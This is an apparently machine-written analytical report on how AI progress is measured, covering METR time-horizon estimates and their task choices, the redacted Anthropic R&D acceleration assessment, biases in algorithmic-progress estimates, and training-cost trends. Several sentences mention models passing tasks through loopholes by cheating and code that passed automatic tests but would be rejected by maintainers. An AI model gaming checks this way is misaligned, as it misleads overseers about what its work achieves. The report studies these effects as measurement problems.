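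A slow baseline would inflate the ratio even if every recent score were correct. A current rate of 29 points a year and a ratio of 1.9 imply an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. If Anthropic's normal rate were 18 points a year, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of only 1.6x. Epoch AI estimates that the best public models improved by 15.5 points a year after April 2024, which is some evidence that Anthropic's baseline was not especially slow. The comparison is rough because the two indices use different tests and the periods do not match exactly.

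METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that it had based them partly on redacted material.

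The company under study therefore also selected which evidence was published. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. Outsiders cannot check this, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers to speed up.

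An earlier estimate shows how much a company's wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an August 2026 report in which Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR used the private figures to estimate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

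## Which tasks are used to measure capability

A model's time horizon depends on the tasks METR gives it as well as on the model. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, which contain longer software and research tasks, and SWAA, which contains very short ones. METR could not sample tasks at random because no complete list of software and research work exists. Adding, removing or retiming tasks changes the time horizon estimates, and it also changes the fitted growth rate if the estimates for early and recent models change by different factors.

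### The formula behind a time horizon

METR assumes that a model's probability of completing a task, p, falls with the human completion time t along an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length t at which its probability of success p is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. With β = 0.6, roughly the average for METR's original tasks, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 77% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

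METR runs each model several times on every task and finds the h and β that make the results most likely, giving less weight to tasks that belong to large families of similar tasks. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is about a fifth of the 50% horizon when β = 0.6.

Tasks that a model almost always or almost never completes give little information about h. For a fixed β, one extra success raises log₂ h by about

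1 / (β × Σ p(1 − p))

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a task at the horizon and only 0.05 for a task with a 95% success rate. If few tasks are near the horizon, the sum is small and a single result can change the estimate a lot. The table shows a simplified case where every task takes eight hours, the model tries each one once, and β is 0.6.

| Tasks | Completed | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
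| 20 | 10 | 8 hours |
| 20 | 11 | 10 hours |
| 4 | 2 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 28 hours |
| 4 | 4 | No finite estimate |

Running a model again on the same task improves a capability estimate less than adding a new task. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's estimate of GPT-5's capability therefore depended more on which tasks of that length were included than on how many times GPT-5 attempted them.

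### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the capability of many of the same models on a changed set of tasks, and comparing the results shows how much the choice of tasks affects the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass by cheating.

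| Fit window | Doubling time with 170 tasks | Doubling time with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (3.6x a year) | 196 days (3.6x a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6x a year) | 131 days (6.9x a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10x a year) | 89 days (17x a year) |

The recent trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell while those for newer ones rose. The horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%.

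METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available or needed different software, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The comparison therefore reflects a change of models as well as a change of tasks, but the change of models seems to have mattered little. METR's announcement gives old and new estimates for seven models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. A line fitted to those seven has a doubling time of about 174 days with the old estimates and 138 with the new ones. This is a fall of 21%, the same percentage as the fall from 165 to 131 days.

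METR also switched to different software for running the tests. When it ran five models on the old tasks with the old and new software, the changes in their time horizons ranged from a 35% fall for GPT-4o to a 34% rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three models tested on the new tasks had almost the same horizons with either software. METR concluded that the software explained only a small share of the revision.

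The unchanged figure for 2019 to 2025 is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Both versions of the long trend use the old estimates for these influential early models.

The new doubling time since 2023 is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks came from the old one, so chance alone should produce a smaller difference than the interval suggests. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. An analyst therefore cannot say which doubling time is right without first defining the kind of work the tasks should represent.

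The revision made individual estimates more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timings from successful human attempts for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the original 14, and relied on estimated times for the rest.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, put current growth at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. METR's own figures since 2023 range from 4.6x to 17x, depending on the tasks and the starting year.

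### The March 2026 sensitivity study

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the estimates. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, so its estimate depended most on the few tasks at the top of the range.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
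| Correction for errors in task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Dropping these tasks usually changed a model's horizon by no more than 5–10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, which Claude Opus 4.5 had never done. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks that involve optimising a program or model. Barry suspected that the result mainly reflected how much a handful of tasks could move an estimate.

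Better results on the short tasks lower the 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Such failures are extremely unlikely under the logistic curve, so fitting them flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve also predicts more success on very long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. Replacing the failures with successes makes the curve steeper, which cuts the 50% horizon to nine hours and almost doubles the 80% horizon.

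For recent models, other curve shapes lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) later found that this version beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

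Errors in the task times are harder to correct. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have been overestimated. If true task lengths were centred on one hour with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and estimates contained the error Barry found, tasks estimated to take 16 hours would typically take about 10.

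Barry tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. For the second correction, he added more error to the task times, measured the effect, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, but he considered the size of the correction very uncertain. The second correction made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5.

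Correcting only the newest models' horizons also changes the growth rate, though by less than it changes the horizons themselves. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, horizons double about 8.4 times in three years. Lowering only the final estimate by 36% would remove about 0.6 of a doubling and lengthen the doubling time, measured from the first model to the last, to 142 days. A line fitted to all the models would change less.

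### The 16-hour limit and the November 2026 tasks

METR warns about estimates above 16 hours because few of its tasks are that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and Barry notes that none takes more than 30 hours. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

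When a model completes most of the available tasks, its 50% point is near or beyond the length of the longest ones. The results can show that the model is better than earlier models, but not how quickly its success would fall on longer tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

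The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a newer set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

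That rate is about 10x a year, which is between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The exponential trend therefore continued after METR added tasks long enough to test the newest models. But an increase in the doubling time from 89 to about 110 days would not by itself show a slowdown, because the January revision changed the doubling time by a similar amount with a much smaller change to the tasks.

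### Tasks chosen because AI might soon solve them

Like most benchmark builders, METR mainly creates tasks that models cannot yet do but might be able to do in one or two years. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, writing for METR in response to critics, acknowledges that this could cause selection bias, even though METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models.

Bias in task selection affects the estimated growth rate of time horizons if it differs between short and long tasks. Suppose METR chose short tasks almost at random but kept long ones only if they looked feasible for AI. Measured success would then fall too slowly with task length, recent models would get horizons that were too long, and growth would look too fast. If METR instead added long tasks because current models failed them, growth could look too slow.

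Kwa also accepts that there were too few tasks in the range that mattered most for new models. METR had limited the original set to about 170 tasks because it prioritized quality over quantity and because building tasks and timing people on them was expensive. He considers the set adequate for estimating the long-run doubling time, but not for comparing models of similar ability. For example, he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

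Nguyen and Fithian found a related problem with tasks of intermediate length. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they let a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with human completion time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The mix of tasks could produce such a flat stretch because, as Barry points out, some types of task happen to be more common at certain lengths.

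If models improved steadily, their measured horizons would rise quickly across the flat stretch and more slowly afterwards. The best models crossed most of it between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In METR's January figures, horizons doubled about every 174 days between those two models, and about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Because growth was faster after the flat stretch, the stretch is unlikely to explain the acceleration in 2025. It does make the earlier growth look faster than it would on a steady measure of difficulty.

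### The people who set the task times

METR timed skilled software engineers, machine learning specialists and cybersecurity professionals with an average of about five years' experience. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. The people METR timed also knew little about each task beforehand, so someone familiar with the project would usually be faster too. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelance contractor.

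METR replies that it applied its choices consistently, and that a uniform error would not change the growth rate. The same applies to its use of a geometric mean to combine successful attempts, although an ordinary average would raise task times by about 25%.

METR leaves failed human attempts out of the task times because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone works on a task for six hours without finishing, that is some evidence that it takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

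An error in the longest task lengths changes the estimated doubling time less when the trend covers a wider range. METR's task lengths span roughly a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks really took half as long as recorded, a trend across that whole range would have 12.3 doublings, and its doubling time would be 8% longer. But measured horizons doubled only 6.5 times from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so the same error at the recent end would lengthen that doubling time by 18%.

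This supports a concern that Kwa attributes to his METR colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in the estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. *WeirdML Time Horizons* shows how uncertain such estimates can be. It asked four AI models how long 17 machine learning tasks would take a typical human researcher, and their answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author's own estimates for three of the tasks were lower than the models', by a factor of three for a modest score and eight for a nearly perfect one. An error that grows with difficulty in this way affects the slope of the trend as well as its level.

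Another possible bias, which ErnestScribbler could not test for, is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. Recent models' horizons would then be underestimated, and growth would look slower than it was.

### Automatic grading

METR's original tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, like the tasks companies use in reinforcement learning but unlike much real work. Kwa argues that some overestimation of capability is hard to avoid, because METR would have to build automatically graded tasks that are more realistic than those the companies use for training.

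METR's *Notes* give an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the automatic tests. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they succeed much less often when people judge the whole result.

The measured growth rate would be too high if companies' training improved automatic scores faster than the quality of the work. METR's November update tested some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed AI evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap between automatic scores and the quality of the work, but a single round of tests cannot show whether it is growing.

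### Time horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* checked whether the trend was specific to METR's own tasks. It covered nine existing benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some information on how long the tasks take people. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed β = 0.6 and calculated the time horizon that would produce that score.

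| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if the slope β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. Below that slope, doubling the time a task takes humans multiplies a model's odds of failure by less than 1.28, so task length hardly predicts whether the model will succeed. METR excluded Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, for this reason. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would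 mostly reflect the weak link between video length and difficulty.

The rule is a sensible way to decide where a time horizon has a clear meaning, but it makes the remaining domains less representative of overall AI progress. METR also excluded individual models with low slopes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the slope weakened as models approached the maximum score, so this exclusion is most likely to remove the strongest models.

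Growth can also look faster when early models are missing from the data. The public results for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, start with Claude 3 Haiku. METR thought the larger Claude 3 Opus would probably have scored much better.

METR acknowledged that people may create benchmarks in fields where they expect rapid progress, which would over-represent fast-growing domains. The self-driving data, the only series in the study that did not come from a benchmark, had the slowest growth. The study is good evidence that METR's software tasks are not unusual among intellectual benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about work that has no benchmark.

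### Comparisons with real use

AI companies have begun to publish success rates for tasks that their own staff give to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Fitting METR's curve through the middle of these two ranges gives a rough 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The October horizon is about one-eighteenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new tasks, but the growth rates are much closer.

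The gap is different at an 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

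That conclusion depends partly on the chosen success rate. On the same rough curve for OpenAI, the 50% horizon rises 2.6-fold from March to October, but the 80% horizon rises by less than a third, from 13 to 16 minutes. The curve became flatter as success on long tasks improved. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they come from extending the curve well below two hours, the task length at which the data start.

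Company data avoid the problem of artificial tasks but introduce another kind of selection, because staff choose which tasks to give to AI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, cites OpenAI's warning that the mix of these tasks may have changed as the models improved.

The effect could be large because success varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If staff split their requests equally between the two, overall success would be 52%. If they learned to make 70% of their requests for the easier kind, it would rise to 63% with no improvement in the models. If growing trust led them to make 70% of their requests for the harder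 kind, it would fall to 41%, which could mask real improvement in the models.

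## Bias in estimates of algorithmic progress

AI models improve partly because developers use more compute and partly because they use better methods and data. Algorithmic progress is the second part, measured as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so most estimate it as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate productivity growth, as the output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. An error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in estimated algorithmic progress.

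### Dividing the effect of time by the effect of compute

The simplest version fits

performance = a + k × ln(compute) + m × year

If performance rises by k for each unit increase in ln(compute) and by m for each year of better methods, a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(m/k). With k at 0.2 and m at 0.3, algorithmic progress is 4.5x a year. This estimate is sensitive to k. With the same m, it is 7.4x if k is 0.15 and 3.3x if k is 0.25.

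The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on standard collections of text and fitted

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), D is the amount of training data and t is the date in years. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D. The efficiency with which models use parameters grows at a rate of a/α, and the efficiency with which they use data grows at b/β.

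Ho and colleagues' estimates were 0.004/0.068 ≈ 0.06 for parameters and 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 for data. These add up to 0.96, or growth of 2.6x a year. Their headline figure, the median from repeated resampling, is that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to growth of 2.7x a year. They warned that developers had introduced better algorithms and larger scale at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

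### How the choice of scale biases the estimate

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that the estimates may be biased as well as imprecise. The fitted equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods on a given date. In practice, some have better methods than others, and developers can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how far to scale up. A model's scale may therefore be correlated with the quality of its methods, which the dataset does not record.

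To show the effect, Whitfill simplified the equation to the data term alone and took logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − bt − βε

Here ε is how far a developer's efficiency is above or below the average for that date. The regression leaves out the last term. If developers with better methods also use more data, their lower loss comes from both, but the regression attributes all of it to the data. The estimated β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, b/β, is too low.

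In Whitfill's theorem, the bias in b/β has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε. The theorem holds if datasets have grown over time, more data lowers loss, algorithms have improved, and any negative relationship between scale and quality is not too strong.

The proof also gives the size of the bias. Let r be the true rate of progress, g the yearly growth in ln D, and q the slope of ε against ln D among models of the same date. In a large sample, the estimated rate is

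(r + g)/(1 + q) − g

and the theorem's last assumption is that q is greater than −1. For example, suppose that algorithms improve 3x a year and datasets grow 4x a year.

| Efficiency of a developer that uses ten times as much data as its contemporaries | q | Estimated progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times theirs | 0.5 | 1.3x a year |
| 1.6 times theirs | 0.2 | 2.0x a year |
| The same | 0 | 3.0x a year |
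| 1/1.6 of theirs | −0.2 | 5.6x a year |
| 1/3.2 of theirs | −0.5 | 36x a year |

The regression correctly measures how fast loss falls overall but misjudges how much of the improvement comes from data and how much from methods. Negative correlations cause larger errors than positive ones because they bring the estimated effect of data close to zero, and the calculation divides by that effect.

Whitfill suggests that the correlation could be positive because companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. It could also be negative, because a company with much better algorithms than its rivals may be able to lead without scaling up.

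The rules for admitting models to a dataset could also produce a negative correlation. If a small model attracts attention only when it performs unusually well for its size, while a large one attracts attention regardless, the small models in the dataset will tend to have better methods. Estimates of algorithmic progress would then be too high even if developers chose the scale of their models at random.

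Whitfill then simulated the bias using the dates and dataset sizes of the models in the 2024 study. He set true progress at a continuously compounded rate of 45% a year (about 1.6x), roughly half the rate Ho and colleagues found for data efficiency, and ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation between scale and quality. On the same basis, the regression estimated only 16.5% a year (about 1.2x) at a correlation of 0.5, and 93% (about 2.5x) at −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much methods vary between developers, which Whitfill had to assume, and he advised readers not to take the exact figures too seriously.

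### The ninefold discrepancy

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study's estimate is biased upwards. The study estimated β at 0.04, but other researchers had estimated it at about 0.37 in experiments that varied the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed. Since the rate of progress is b/β, Whitfill suggested as a first pass that the study had overstated it about ninefold. Dividing the continuous rate by nine would mean that data efficiency grew about 1.1x a year instead of 2.5x.

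He added that the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Within that range, a published scaling law with a small exponent and one with a much larger exponent predict similar changes in loss, so the data can hardly distinguish between them. They also tested whether the difference came from omitting the part of the loss that no model can eliminate, but including it gave very similar exponents.

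Whitfill's own formula suggests that selection cannot explain the whole gap. Lowering β from 0.37 to 0.04 would require a q of about −0.89, which would mean that the estimate of b is also too high. Correcting both would make true progress negative if datasets had grown by more than about 12% a year. Datasets grew much faster than that, and no one thinks algorithms got worse. The ninefold figure corrects only β, so it is not a consistent estimate of the bias, although progress may still be overstated by a smaller amount.

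Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, accepted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the criticism was potentially devastating. He also reported that updated data had widened the study's interval to between 1.5x and 64x a year, with the central estimate still about 3x.

### Estimating the effect of compute within model families

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of this problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. It fits

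capability = k × ln(compute) + b

within families of models that share the same algorithms and data, so that differences in quality between developers cannot affect k. It then calculates b for each model and measures how fast b rises over time. The families were Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year:

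e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6x a year

The paper's main analysis left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Their recorded compute does not include the larger model's, so they can look extremely efficient.

| Approach | Algorithmic progress a year | Range or 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate: k from model families, no distilled models | 6x | 1x to 50x across families |
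| The same, using models with record b instead of record capability | 9x | 3x to 40x across families |
| Distilled models included | 5x | 2x to 40x across families |
| k from all models together, record capability | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| k from all models together, record b | 3.5x | 2.6x to 4.8x |
| One regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x |

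Including distilled models made little difference. It also allowed the paper to add a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, so the small change could come from either the distillation or the added family. Excluding distilled models is difficult anyway, because companies often do not say whether they used distillation.

Pooling all the models has a larger effect and lowers the estimate. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to models of all dates attributes some of the algorithmic improvement to compute. This raises k to 0.22, which alone would reduce the main estimate from 6x to about 3.9x. With a higher k, compute also accounts for more of the rise in capability, so b rises by only 0.21 a year, which lowers the estimate further, to 2.7x. The pooled estimates have the narrowest intervals because they use the most models, but those intervals do not account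 for this bias.

Using model families also has a weakness, because the result depends on a few models from one company. The estimate is 4x a year from LLaMA 2 alone and 20x a year from LLaMA 3.1 alone. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

Whitfill's criticism applies most to the regression on compute and date. This regression implies a k of about 0.12, lower than the family average. Worse methods in models with unusually high compute for their date would lower k, but LLaMA 3.1 alone gives the same k, so the difference could be noise.

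Direct comparisons of two models can be misleading when the models come out close together. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that difference over a year would give progress of 5¹², or about 240 millionfold. With any approach, overestimating recent models' compute would make their methods look less efficient than they are.

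### Flattering benchmarks and weak baselines

Another way to estimate efficiency gains is to collect published results for individual techniques. Davidson, Denain and colleagues did this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as giving a model tools or asking it to reason step by step. For each technique, they estimated how much training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement. For most, the increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than twentyfold.

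They did not run their own experiments, so they relied on comparisons that other researchers had chosen to publish. They warned that researchers might pick the measures and datasets on which their technique looked best. Researchers are also more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it is flattering, and the gain cannot be calculated without such a comparison.

The gain for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, depended heavily on the benchmark. It was more than 3,900-fold when human judges rated how well the model followed instructions, which OpenAI had trained it to do, but many standard language benchmarks showed no gain.

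A large estimate of algorithmic progress can also mean that extra compute barely raises scores on a particular benchmark. Google's Minerva was a language model with additional training on carefully cleaned mathematical and scientific text. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this training raised scores as much as a fivefold increase in compute would on two easier benchmarks, and as much as a 1,700-fold increase would on MATH, a harder one. They considered some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high and suspected that the assumed relationship between compute and scores was wrong.

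Selective reporting has a larger effect when analysts multiply gains. If three techniques each have a true gain of 3x but researchers publish results that suggest 5x for each, the combined gain appears to be 125x instead of 27x. Even accurate figures can overstate the total if the techniques overlap.

Benchmark scores for whole models could have a similar bias if developers train for the tests they intend to report. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared benchmarks for which at least one major developer had reported a score with benchmarks for which none had. Models appeared 0.12 capability units better on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test covered only benchmarks from 2024 onwards and cannot show whether the gap has grown.

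### Experiments that fix the methods or the compute

Experimenters who train the models themselves can avoid the problem of developers choosing their own scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Multiplying the separate gains gave a combined gain of 21.7x, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9x.

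They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that Transformers largely replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, added estimates for other innovations, and arrived at a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. Ho and colleagues had extrapolated their own rate to a gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023.

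These results also cast doubt on the observational method's usual assumption that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the saving grows with scale, and developers use more compute each year, efficiency seems to improve even when no one invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern models that differ only in compute. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not rise when measured against ordinary Transformers.

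The experiments covered only small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude in compute. With measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, changing the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% moved the total from 485x to 35,860x, or from about 1.8x to 2.6x a year. The experiments did not test better data, and more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM. They also covered only a selection of innovations, which may have left out less well-known ones.

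In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 and better data by a factor of 12. Together they gave an improvement of 1.57x a year, well below the 3x a year from the observational study. Over six years, that compounds to about 15x, which is less than the 44x obtained by multiplying the two factors.

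Patel and Han's lower rate does not prove that the observational estimate is too high. They note that some improvements help only at larger scales, and that others make very large training runs possible without saving compute in small ones. Careful data filtering, however, may matter less for large models. Patel and Han also represented each year with one recipe and one dataset, and did not test synthetic data.

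The choice of benchmark also affected the results. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so much of the Pile's specialised material may have been of little use. A programming test could have produced a different ranking.

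Whitfill suggests that researchers who cannot run large experiments could instead look for an event that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A chip shortage could reduce compute use, but if it lasted, it could also affect algorithm quality. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have produced algorithms suited to large scales because they were scaling up, and that with limited compute they might instead find better ways to use small training runs.

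## Selection in training cost and price trends

Better methods reduce the compute a developer needs, but the cost of that compute follows its own trends. Cost datasets are much smaller than compute datasets because developers seldom publish what they spend and chips often have no list price.

### The cost of the largest training runs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) started with 276 notable models that had compute figures and dated from October 2015 to December 2023. It kept 41 whose training runs were among the ten largest at release. The cost of training these models grew 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x.

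The estimate covers the energy used in the final training run and the value that the hardware lost during it:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is roughly the share of its value a chip loses in a year as better chips appear. When a developer had not disclosed its chip-hours, the researchers could calculate them from training compute. In those cases, overestimating compute also overestimates cost.

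Assumptions that affect every model alike have little effect on the trend. When Cottier and colleagues roughly doubled the assumed rate at which hardware loses value, estimated costs rose by 30% on average, but the growth rate did not change significantly.

They also compared the top-ten rule with three other ways of choosing frontier models. Most gave similar results, but keeping the 20% of models furthest above the compute trend gave a flatter line. They attributed this to an artificially flat compute floor, which left out many early models. The floor rises only as fast as the trend, so if the leading models' compute is growing faster than that, the floor excludes many of them early on and few later.

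For example, suppose the leading models are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.2 OOM above the trend at first, and between 0.8 and 1.6 OOM above it eight years later. A cut-off at 0.8 OOM above the trend removes the lower half of the early group and none of the late group. This raises the early average from 0.8 to 1.0 and leaves the late average at 1.2, so the measured slope is 0.025 OOM a year too low.

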